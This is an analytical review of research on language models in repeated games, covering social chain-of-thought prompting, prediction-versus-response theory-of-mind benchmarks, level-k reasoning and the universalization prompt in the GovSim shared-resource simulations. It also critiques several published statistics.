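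On this reading, SCoT added slightly less than one match to a game of ten rounds, far less than the improvement from 54 to 89% with programs. One likely reason is that people adapt. When the basic GPT-4 keeps choosing its favorite, a sensible person can choose it too and earn 7 points a round, whereas a script that always picks its own favorite never will. SCoT therefore has fewer mismatches to prevent when the partner is a person.

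SCoT may also have changed which player gives way. If GPT-4 with SCoT yielded to people as it yielded to stubborn programs, part of the participants' gain would come from getting 10 points instead of 7 in rounds where the players would have matched anyway. The article compares only the participants' scores, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4 gained.

#### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The human experiment is also the main article's only test of SCoT in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a correct forecast gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had cooperated in all ten rounds with programs that never defected, earning 80 points. It generally didn't return to cooperating after a program defected. Against the program that defects only in round 1, it cooperated in that round and defected in the other nine, earning 90 points.

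This behavior also persisted under most changes of wording. Joint cooperation with that script stayed at or below 10% in every combination of labels and units except two that used coins.

A player like this is a demanding partner for people. If a person defects once in round 4 out of curiosity, the two players can both cooperate in at most three rounds. SCoT raised joint cooperation somewhat. With logistic regression, the estimate of 0.24 means odds about 1.27 times as high, which would raise a rate of 50% to 56%. GPT-4 may have become more forgiving, or people may have had fewer reasons to defect, but the overall rate isn't enough to tell which.

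People cooperated more with GPT-4 without scoring more. The gains and losses from an extra round of joint cooperation can partly cancel, because the effect on a person's score depends on the result it replaces. A person who would otherwise have exploited GPT-4 drops from 10 points to 8, one who would have been in mutual defection rises from 5 to 8, and one whom GPT-4 would have exploited rises from 0 to 8.

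An effect on people's scores would also be hard to detect. If cooperation rose by 6 percentage points and every additional cooperative round replaced mutual defection, the average score would rise by only 0.18 points per round. The interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 0.31 to a gain of 0.51, so the data don't show a change but are compatible with a gain of 0.18.

#### Did people think they were playing a person?

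Participants guessed "human" more often when GPT-4 used SCoT (estimate 0.54). The printed interval, 0.05 to 0.42, must be wrong because it does not contain the estimate. It is identical to the interval for joint cooperation, so somebody probably copied it by mistake. The article reports a z value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 8.31, which implies an interval from about 0.41 to 0.67.

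Even that interval looks too narrow. Each person made two guesses, 390 in total, and a logistic regression on that many yes-or-no answers would normally have a standard error of about 0.2. The reported z value implies a standard error of 0.065, roughly what the analysis would give if it counted each guess once for every round of its game. A standard error of 0.2 would widen the interval to about 0.14 to 0.94. SCoT would still make GPT-4 seem more human, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain.

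The estimates for matching and joint cooperation may have a related problem. Their standard errors are a little over 0.09, about what logistic regression would give if all 1,950 rounds of a game type were independent. Rounds with the same partner are not independent, since two stubborn players can fail to match many times in a row and one defection can prevent cooperation for the rest of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the analysis didn't fully account for this, the evidence for more joint cooperation, already the weaker of the two results, is weaker than its P value of 0.01 implies. The comparison of scores is less vulnerable to this problem because its test statistic reflects the number of people, not rounds.

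According to Helmholtz Munich, people often couldn't tell that they were playing with an AI. The experiment had no group that played with real people, so we don't know how often participants would have guessed "human" for a human partner. Participants also had little information to judge by, since they never saw their partner and read only a sequence of choices between two options. Their guesses are weaker evidence that SCoT made GPT-4 indistinguishable from a person than that it made GPT-4's play seem more natural.

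### Was it the prediction that helped?

There are at least two possible explanations for the improvement. Thinking about the partner may have helped, or GPT-4 may have needed only the chance to reason about anything relevant before answering, which SCoT also gave it. Akata and colleagues acknowledge that SCoT has much in common with chain-of-thought prompting, which often improves answers on tasks that involve no partner.

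The main article reports no control in which GPT-4 wrote equally long notes about its own payoffs, without being asked about the other player, before choosing. Such a control could have separated the two explanations. If GPT-4 had coordinated as well in this control as it did with SCoT, the social part of the prompt would have been unnecessary.

I think the forecast still deserves some credit. As player 1, GPT-4 began to alternate in the same round that it became able to predict its partner's moves, and it consistently gave way to partners whose next move was obvious. Longer reasoning about payoffs alone would not reveal whether the partner was about to choose football or ballet, but it could lead GPT-4 to look at the history and make the forecast without being asked.

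SCoT may also have worked by telling GPT-4 to use its prediction when choosing a move. GPT-4 could already predict the alternation without the SCoT prompt, but the basic version may not have connected that prediction to its choice.

It is unclear how far the finding extends, because the researchers report SCoT results for one model in two games. They developed the prompt in response to a failure in the Battle of the Sexes, then measured its success in the same game. Their survey already included other biased games, as well as second-best games in which GPT-4 scored even lower, and they could have used these to test whether SCoT helps with coordination in general. They chose SCoT for the human experiment because it had changed the models' behavior most reliably in the earlier simulations.

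Akata and colleagues nevertheless suggest building a similar social prompt into language models, much as some developers have made chain-of-thought reasoning a default. In a Helmholtz Munich press release, Akata describes the research as heading toward an AI that can encourage patients to keep taking their medication or support someone through anxiety. Such conversations have no payoff table or fixed pair of options, and people may be unsure of their own interests. One extra match in ten rounds of a game is a useful result about GPT-4, but it is very indirect evidence about such systems.

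## Why do models predict a partner correctly and still play badly?

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner that alternated between the two options, but it kept choosing the option with the higher payoff for itself. A failure like this has at least four possible explanations. A model may not make the prediction unless the prompt asks for it. It may make the prediction but not use it when choosing. It may use the prediction but fail to work out the best response. Or its training may have given it a habit, such as always defecting, that doesn't depend on the partner. Asking for a prediction fixes the first problem and may help with the second, but it does little about the other two.

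### Scoring predictions and moves separately

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others think, want or will do. In the position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, which is responding rationally to it. They argue that most tests for language models measure only the predictions. Testing only predictions is reasonable for people, who normally act on what they expect, but nobody has shown that language models do the same. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), also discusses this gap between predicting and responding.

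Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind as the share of moves a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the number of points a player loses compared with the best possible play against the same partner. Over T rounds,

regret per round = (1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is what the player earned in round t and r*ₜ is what the best strategy would have earned. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player that takes the model's predictions as true and always plays the best response to them. If this regret is low while the model's own regret is high, the model is losing points somewhere after the prediction.

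Their first experiment uses Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The partner plays the same move in all 100 rounds, so a player that chooses at random has an expected regret of 1 point per round.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
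| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |

The learning program starts without the payoff table and finds out by trial and error what each move earns. Llama-2 70B had the payoffs in its prompt and predicted nearly every move, yet played about as well as chance. Riemer and colleagues noticed that models like this choose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. This is the equilibrium strategy because no opponent can exploit it, but it makes little sense against someone who always plays rock.

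I would be cautious about the prediction scores, though. The researchers gave the model the record of play up to the partner's next move and checked which option it rated most likely. After dozens of nearly identical lines, a model can do well at this by continuing the pattern in the text. When the researchers asked Mixtral for the same prediction as a question, its accuracy fell to 59.6%. When they also asked it to reason step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, no better than guessing. The 33.5% figure may be misleading, because the prompt has a question about what the other player chose, followed by the instruction to "choose the best action", so some answers may be the model's own move. Still, the evidence that the model can predict its partner is weaker than the first table suggests.

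### Social prompting with fixed partners

Riemer and colleagues also tested the idea behind SCoT, under the name social prompting. They first got a prediction from the model, then pasted it into a second prompt along the lines of "Given that you predict the other player will choose J, which option is best for you?" In one version the prediction was the model's answer to a question, and in the other it was the most likely continuation of the record.

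The table gives regret per round against partners that always repeat one move. The plain prompt asks for a move in the same format as social prompting, so it is the natural baseline. The chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to think step by step but doesn't ask for a prediction. Akata and colleagues reported no such control in their main article.

| Game and model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Social, prediction from a question | Social, prediction from continuing the record |
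|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Mixtral | 0.881 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Llama-3 70B | 0.444 | 0.213 | 0.256 | 0.378 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Mistral Large 2 | 0.181 | – | 0.126 | – |
| Battle of the Sexes: Mixtral | 2.518 | 2.169 | 2.557 | 2.082 |
| Battle of the Sexes: Llama-3 70B | 1.391 | 2.475 | 1.613 | 3.437 |
| Battle of the Sexes: Mistral Large 2 | 1.955 | – | 1.724 | – |
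| Prisoner's Dilemma: Mixtral | 2.365 | 0.955 | 1.569 | 1.098 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Llama-3 70B | 0.996 | 0.892 | 0.550 | 0.803 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Mistral Large 2 | 0.688 | – | 0.585 | – |

Social prompting lowered regret in every comparison in Rock, Paper, Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Results were mixed in the Battle of the Sexes, where a correct prediction should help most. Regret fell in two of the five comparisons, rose slightly in two, and more than doubled in one, reaching 3.437 for Llama-3. That is close to the 3.5 that a player would get by always insisting on its favorite option, if both kinds of partner are equally common. Llama-3 predicted its partner's moves correctly 88.9% of the time in these games but still played worse than it did without the prompt.

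Social prompting also had no consistent advantage over ordinary chain-of-thought. Llama-3 did better with social prompting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and worse in Rock, Paper, Scissors, while in the Battle of the Sexes the result depended on how the researchers obtained the prediction. This weakens the case that SCoT worked for GPT-4 because the model predicted its partner, although Riemer and colleagues tested the same idea without replicating the original experiment. They used other models, played 100 rounds instead of ten, let chance affect the answers, and had no partner that alternates.

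In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects in every round against these partners has zero regret, so lower regret doesn't mean more cooperation. Social prompting cut Llama-3's regret from 0.996 to 0.550, so the model must have defected more often against at least one of these partners.

Riemer and colleagues propose checking whether a set of partners tests adaptation by taking the best strategy against one partner and measuring how much it loses against another. Against fixed partners, with the paper's payoffs, the average loss per round is 1 point for Rock, Paper, Scissors, 4.25 for the Battle of the Sexes, and zero for the Prisoner's Dilemma. By this criterion, the Prisoner's Dilemma results against fixed partners provide little evidence about functional theory of mind.

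### Partners that react

A partner that reacts is harder to predict. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), tested this with three OpenAI models in ten-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors. Against a partner that never changed its move, GPT-4 made the right choice consistently after about three rounds. It also improved over time against partners that cycled through two or three moves. But against partners that copied or countered the model's previous move, it did only slightly better than the weaker models. Against a partner that chose its favorite move 70% of the time, all three models did about as well as random guessing.

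GPT-3.5 sometimes described its partner's cycle correctly and then concluded that the partner followed no particular pattern. When the prediction is wrong, prompting the model to act on it can't help much.

Riemer and colleagues tested models over 100 rounds against partners that reacted to the model's moves. The partner played tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, copied the model's last choice in the Battle of the Sexes, and played whatever would have beaten the model's last move in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Social prompting in this test used the prediction the model made by continuing the record. The table's caption omits the measure, but the learning program's scores match regrets listed elsewhere in the paper, so lower scores are better here too.

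| Game and model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Mixtral | 1.224 | 1.052 | 1.304 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Llama-3 70B | 1.174 | 1.029 | 1.112 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors: Mistral Large 2 | 1.064 | 1.007 | 0.903 |
| Battle of the Sexes: Mixtral | 1.484 | 4.654 | 1.257 |
| Battle of the Sexes: Llama-3 70B | 1.377 | 4.468 | 2.448 |
| Battle of the Sexes: Mistral Large 2 | 2.167 | 0.223 | 2.021 |
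| Prisoner's Dilemma: Mixtral | 1.074 | 2.604 | 1.674 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Llama-3 70B | 2.770 | 2.761 | 2.759 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Mistral Large 2 | 2.581 | 2.657 | 2.668 |

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, nearly every result is about as bad as random play or worse, while the learning program reached 0.211. In the Battle of the Sexes, the best strategy against a partner that copies is to choose one's own favorite every time. GPT-4 lost many points against an alternating partner by sticking to its favorite, but the same behavior would be nearly perfect against a copying partner, so a low regret could again come from a fixed habit.

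In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best strategy against the fixed partners is to defect every round, but against tit for tat it is to cooperate until the last round. Constant defection against tit for tat has a regret of 2.97 and random play about 2.27. Llama-3 and Mistral Large 2 did worse than random play with all three prompts.

We can check whether a model adapts to its partner by comparing its regret against the two kinds of partner. A player that ignored its partner and cooperated at random in 28% of rounds would have a regret of about 1.0 against fixed partners (if the two types of fixed partner are equally common) and 2.78 against tit for tat. With the plain prompt, Llama-3's figures are 0.996 and 2.770. Other ways of playing could produce the same figures, but these results are no evidence that Llama-3 treated the partners differently.

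With social prompting, Mixtral did adapt somewhat to its partner. Its regret was 1.098 against fixed partners and 1.674 against tit for tat. A player that ignored its partner and had the same regret against fixed partners would have a regret of at least about 2.08 against tit for tat. The same calculation shows no adaptation with the plain or chain-of-thought prompts. This favors social prompting, but with the plain prompt Mixtral cooperated more readily with everyone, and its regret against tit for tat was even lower.

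### Supplying the correct prediction

An experimenter can test whether bad play comes from the prediction or from a later step by giving the model the correct prediction. Fan and colleagues did this in a single-round game where the opponent chooses between X and Y, and Y always earns the opponent more. A player who sees this can conclude that the opponent will choose Y and then find its own best response.

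In one version, the models chose immediately. In another, they predicted the opponent's choice and then made their own in the same conversation. In a third, the prompt told them what the opponent would choose. The researchers ran 20 games for each of four payoff tables. The ranges show the lowest and highest results across the tables.

| Model | Best response when choosing immediately | Correct predictions when asked first | Best response after predicting | Best response when told |
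|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 5–40% | 30–75% | 0–30% | 10–75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10–50% | 95–100% | 25–65% | 80–95% |
| GPT-4 | 0–10% | 95–100% | 60–75% | 100% |

Asking for the prediction helped GPT-4 a lot in this game, which is early evidence for the idea behind SCoT. But GPT-4 still chose wrongly in at least a quarter of games, even though its predictions were almost always right. It made no mistakes when the prompt stated the same information as a fact, so it could work out the best response but did not consistently rely on a prediction it had just made.

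Fan and colleagues read through the mistakes and found two patterns. Some models, mainly GPT-3.5, compared the payoffs without using their prediction, while changing the prediction when choosing a move was more common with GPT-4. They suggest presenting a model's own prediction to it as if it were given information.

GPT-4's result when choosing immediately is also odd, because guessing would be right half of the time. The researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options in half of the games, so a preference for one label would also have been right about half of the time. Something about the payoffs must have led GPT-4 to choose the wrong option.

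The models Riemer and colleagues tested had more trouble choosing the best response. The researchers told Llama-3 its partner's actual next move in every round, but its regret was still 0.238 in Rock, Paper, Scissors, 1.343 in the Battle of the Sexes and 0.839 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, higher than the learning program's in all three games. When they also asked it to maximize its points, its regret fell to 0.153, 0.785 and 0.767.

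The missing goal may therefore have caused part of the original shortfall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Llama-3 may also have given some weight to the partner's points, but that can't explain its mismatches in the Battle of the Sexes.

The researchers then removed parts of this last prompt to see what Llama-3 was relying on.

| What the prompt contains, besides the partner's next move | Rock, Paper, Scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's Dilemma |
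|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
| Payoffs only | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| History only | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |

Llama-3 did worse than chance at Rock, Paper, Scissors when its prompt included the payoffs but no history, even though the prompt told it the partner's move. It did well when given the history without the payoffs. The history includes the points earned in each past round, so the model could repeat whatever had won before, and it apparently couldn't work out the winning move from the rules alone. Riemer and colleagues mostly blame the difficulty of reasoning over long prompts. That explanation fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, where removing either the history or the payoffs helped, but in the other two games removing the long history made play much worse.

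### Level-k reasoning and fixed habits

Economists often use levels to describe how far people reason about what others will do. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on. In the standard example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. Unlimited reasoning leads to zero, but people's first guesses average about 37.

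Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes in Fan and colleagues' game look like level-1 play, in which a player assumes its opponent chooses at random and picks the option with the higher average payoff. GPT-3.5 predicted the opponent's choice correctly, but then chose the right option in 60 to 65% of games when the average payoffs were equal, and in only 25 to 35% when they favored the wrong option.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that language models retrieve a level from training according to the type of game and don't revise it during play. This single-author working draft covers only one family of models, Qwen 2.5, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Besides the number game, the models played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player got 20 tokens per round and could put some into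 a shared pot, which paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens for every token in it. A player therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the group gained overall.

Teo first told the models what the other three players would contribute and asked for their own contribution. For each additional token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, similar to people who cooperate if others do. The smallest of the three models in this test gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more. Teo calls this a best response, but a player who wants only to maximize its own tokens should give nothing whatever the others do. So the largest model responds to a prediction when the prompt supplies one.

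In the repeated game, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. But the same model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end than when the prompt announced ten rounds. Teo concludes that the model recognizes the type of game without working through its rounds.

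The final-round result supports this conclusion, but I don't think steady contributions show that the models fail to update their forecasts. All four players in a group ran on the same model with the same settings. Suppose each gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times its forecast of the others' average contribution. If they start at 8 tokens, contributions will rise toward 10 and level off, even though every player updates its forecast each round. Teo wrote a prompt that asks for these forecasts but reports no answers to it. Asking for forecasts while scripted partners gradually reduce their contributions would be a much better test.

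### Which experiments separate the explanations?

Each of these experiments changes one link between the history of play and the model's move.

| Change to the experiment | What the result can tell us |
|---|---|
| Ask for a prediction before the move | If play improves, the model wasn't making the prediction, or wasn't using it, when it only had to choose. |
| State the model's correct prediction as a fact | If play improves again, the model had been giving its own prediction too little weight. |
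| Tell the model the partner's actual next move | Any remaining mistakes come from the best-response step, from a habit, or from a goal other than earning points. |
| Swap the options' labels or payoffs | If the model keeps choosing the same label, it has a habit tied to the wording. |
| Replace a fixed partner with one that reacts | If the model plays the same way, it may have a habit tied to the game. |

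The reason differs between models. GPT-4's errors in Fan and colleagues' game came mostly from not making the prediction or not relying on it, which SCoT is well suited to address. Llama-3 also had trouble choosing the best response, and its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma is consistent with a habit. Better predictions would not have fixed either problem.

None of these experiments can show whether a model made no prediction while choosing its move or made one and ignored it. A prediction requested in a separate prompt shows what the model can predict when asked. Finding out whether it made the same prediction while choosing its move would require examining the model's internal computations.

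In one of Riemer and colleagues' results, a model instead played well while predicting poorly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small reasoning model, had a regret of 0.074 against fixed partners in Rock, Paper, Scissors, slightly better than the learning program. Yet it predicted just 63.7% of their moves, and following those predictions would have raised its regret to 0.544. It also beat the learning program in the Battle of the Sexes with both kinds of partner, though its regret against the reacting partner in Rock, Paper, Scissors was still 0.906. Training in reasoning may not fully explain the good results, because this test used the games' familiar action names instead of neutral letters. If a model already plays well without stating a correct prediction, a prompt that makes it commit to one first could make its play worse.

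## What does the "what if everyone did that?" prompt do in shared-resource simulations?

A prompt that asks for a prediction can fail because the prediction is wrong or because the model doesn't use it. Universalization, which asks "what if everyone did that?", avoids the first problem because it needs no prediction. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues gave the agents a universalization sentence, and groups sustained their shared resource about four months longer on average. But the sentence also included the largest harvest the resource could sustain if everyone took the same amount, so the gain doesn't show that the agents did any moral reasoning.

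### How people universalize

Levine and colleagues wanted to explain why people think it's wrong to skip an election or pick flowers in a public park, even though one vote or one flower makes almost no difference. They focused on threshold problems, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everybody if many do.

In one experiment, participants read about a lake where 20 vacationers fish. A new hook lets each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing happens to the lake, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook. He has asked all the others and knows that none of them will. In one version, the others have enough fish and don't want the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but have decided not to, for the sake of the lake. John's use of the hook would do no damage in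 either version, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second.

The difference between the versions is how many people would use the hook if they felt free to. Levine and colleagues argue that people universalize this freedom, not the act itself. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone did. Most people don't want to be dentists, so everyone can safely feel free to become one. The researchers' model gives the probability that a person finds an act acceptable as

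P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(nᵢ)] + β)),

where U(n) is everyone's combined welfare when n people act, nᵢ is the number who would act if they felt free to, τ is how strongly welfare affects the judgment, and β is a general leaning toward disapproval. If things would go worse with nᵢ people acting than with none, U(0) is larger than U(nᵢ) and approval becomes less likely.

Participants might instead have read the others' restraint as a sign that the community disapproves of the hook. To test this, the researchers wrote two stories in which all the neighbors refuse the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% of participants accepted John's plan, compared with 51% when more than five hooks would destroy the fish population. The neighbors' disapproval was the same in both stories, so it can't explain the difference.

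People also seem to consider everyone's welfare, not just John's. In another story, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but approval of his using the oil still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen wanted to use it too.

Many participants did not universalize. When each person judged six versions with different numbers of interested vacationers, 55% always approved of John's plan and 18% always disapproved. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people exceeded what the lake could bear. These figures exclude the half of the original sample who failed questions about the story. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who heard two versions of a similar story, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

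All of these participants were judging someone else, and none had to give up any fish. The experiments are good evidence that some people universalize when they judge an act, but they didn't test whether universalizing makes people take less.

### One month at the lake

GovSim turns a similar story into a game for five agents. They all run on the same model and read the same rules, except in a separate test where a greedy newcomer joins the group. A run starts with 100 tons of fish, and each month goes as follows.

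1. Each agent reads the rules and a list of its "key memories", reasons step by step, and names a number of tons to catch, without seeing what the others choose. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, the program hands them out one ton at a time, at random, to agents who still want more.
2. A mayor announces how much each fisherman caught.
3. The agents discuss the result in a group chat, where each speaker can name the next one.
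4. Each agent writes down what it wants to remember from the conversation. These notes join the memories it will read before later harvests.
5. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything more.

The simulation stops after twelve months, but the rules refer only to income "in the long run over many months". The agents therefore can't plan to empty the lake in the last month, as players could in a game with a known end.

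Piatti and colleagues wrote two other versions with the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, shepherds decide how many flocks to send to 100 hectares of shared grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution version, factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a river.

A full lake poses a threshold problem like John's. The group can take 50 tons a month without loss, because the lake couldn't hold more than 100 tons next month anyway. If four agents take 5 tons each, the fifth can take 30 without harming anyone. Beyond 50 tons, each extra ton caught means two fewer tons next month. Unlike John, a GovSim agent has no guarantee that the others will hold back.

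The group's sustainability threshold in month t is

f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)},

where h(t) is the stock before the harvest. This is half the stock, or 50 tons for a full lake. Over-usage is the share of individual harvests that exceed the threshold, which for this purpose must mean one agent's share of it.

The published over-usage figures don't quite fit that definition. With Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the lake collapsed after one month in every run. One month has five harvests, so over-usage should be a multiple of 20%. The published figure is 35.71%, or 5/14, with no variation between runs. The program probably divided five excessive harvests by 14 log entries, not all of which were harvests.

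### What happened without the sentence

Piatti and colleagues tested 16 models, all released by May 2024, with five runs per version. Only five models ever lasted a full year.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate over all 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
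| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

The other 11 models had an average survival time of less than two months. Most of them destroyed the resource in the first month of every run, in all three versions.

The arithmetic is the same in every scenario, so the large differences between columns must come from the story or from chance. GPT-4 Turbo preserved the lake in all five runs but lost the pasture after two months in all five. Claude 3 Opus preserved the pasture in four runs and ruined the river in the first month in every run. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because the agents think about only one quantity, fish, instead of two, such as sheep and grass. That may be true on average, but it doesn't explain why Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with the pasture than with the lake.

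Groups that survived often caught much less than they could have. GPT-4o's fishermen averaged 71 tons each over the year, out of a possible 120. In one conversation between GPT-4 agents, the group has just caught 49 tons, and one fisherman warns that they nearly took too much. Another proposes a limit of 40 tons for all five together. The lake would refill to 100 tons after either harvest, so the group would catch less every month under the lower limit, but it would have a margin in case somebody takes too much.

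#### Removing the discussion

To test how much such conversations matter, Piatti and colleagues removed them for the four models with the highest survival rates. They report that over-usage rose by 22 percentage points and conclude that communication is critical. But survival time fell by only about one month on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109). In the fishery, removing discussion did not make the resource collapse sooner for any model. The largest drop was in the pasture, where Claude 3 Opus's survival time fell from 10.2 months to 2.3.

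The problem with the over-usage figures affects the comparison between runs with and without discussion. Without discussion, GPT-4o's figure in the fishery is 31.67%, which matches exactly 95 excessive harvests out of 300. The figures with discussion don't fit a simple count of harvests. If the extra log entries are the agents' remarks, talking lowers measured over-usage even when the harvests stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo's 35% in the pasture with discussion could mean that nearly every harvest was too large, which would be worse than its 74% without discussion. Discussion very probably did reduce overfishing by GPT-4o in the fishery, where measured over-usage was only 0.35%, but the average of 22 points is not reliable.

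### The universalization sentence

Piatti and colleagues suspected that most groups failed because the agents didn't consider what would happen if everyone harvested the way they did, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, they told the agents that "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month", with a number in place of F. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the agents receive this sentence as they decide how much to harvest.

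The published fishery prompt prints only the letter F where the agents would have seen a number. For a full lake, that number was almost certainly 10 tons, each of the five agents' equal share of the 50-ton threshold. Piatti and colleagues define F as f(t), the threshold for the whole group, but a warning about what happens if everyone takes more than 50 tons would be true but useless, since the total catch would exceed 250 tons. The printed prompts for the other versions also suggest a limit for each agent. The pollution prompt refers to each factory owner making more than 10 widgets, and the pasture prompt mentions 10 hectares of grass for each shepherd.

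The prompt is a statement that includes both the supposition that everyone does the same thing and the limit. A fisherman who instead asks himself "what if everyone did that?" has to choose a harvest, imagine all five taking it, work out what would be left, and decide whether that is acceptable. Levine and colleagues also told their participants how many hooks the lake could support, but the participants had to think of universalizing on their own.

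The sentence also doesn't mention right and wrong. The agents are instructed to optimize their own income in the long run, and an agent could follow the sentence for that reason alone. The participants who objected to John's motor oil had nothing to gain.

The number in the sentence changes with the stock, so after a bad month it is only the harvest that keeps the lake at its reduced level. A group that catches exactly this amount never lets the lake recover. This may partly explain why some groups given the sentence survived all twelve months but caught well below the maximum.

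### How much the sentence helped

Piatti and colleagues ran this test on 14 of the models, in 42 combinations of model and version, leaving out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost. They excluded two combinations that already had the maximum survival time. In the other 40, survival time rose by about 4 months on average, each agent's total harvest by 29 units, and efficiency by 24 percentage points (p < 0.001 for each). Survival time increased in 32 of the 40.

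Based on the published survival rates, the number of runs lasting the full year rose from 17 to 78 out of 210 across all 42 combinations. (The entries for Llama-2-70B in the fishery are inconsistent, so the 78 may be 77.) Most groups still lost their resource even when every agent had the sustainable limit in its memory.

The table gives average survival times in months, first without the sentence and then with it.

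| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.0 → 4.5 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 1.0 → 3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.6 | 1.0 → 2.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 → 4.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
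| Qwen-72B | 3.4 → 10.6 | 1.0 → 4.2 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 6.6 | 1.0 → 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8.0 | 1.0 → 5.8 | 1.0 → 8.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 → 12.0 | 2.0 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |

Few combinations of model and scenario gained close to the average of four months. Several went from collapsing immediately to lasting a full year, while others didn't change. The average gain was 6.0 months in the fishery, 3.8 in the pasture and 3.1 in the pollution version. Llama-3-70B went from one month to twelve in the fishery and pollution versions, but with the pasture version of the prompt it still destroyed the pasture in the first month of every run. The pasture prompt is worded more clumsily than the others, which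 may explain this, although Qwen-110B and Claude 3 Haiku did well with the same wording.

At the lake, the sentence also raised catches in groups that were already surviving, from 71 tons per agent to 117 for GPT-4o and from 109 to 120 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's agents reached 120 tons in all five runs and never exceeded the limit, so each agent must have caught exactly 10 tons every month. Both models' agents seem to have used the number in the sentence as a target, which a purely moral appeal for restraint would not have given them.

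### Four tests of skill

To investigate why some models sustained the resource without the sentence, Piatti and colleagues also gave each model four sets of 150 short problems, in which the stock varied between 10 and 100. They compared the scores with survival times in the standard simulation. R² is the share of the variation in survival time between models that a straight-line fit to the test scores accounts for.

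| Test | What the model has to do | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation dynamics | Work out next month's stock if each agent takes a given amount | 0.69 |
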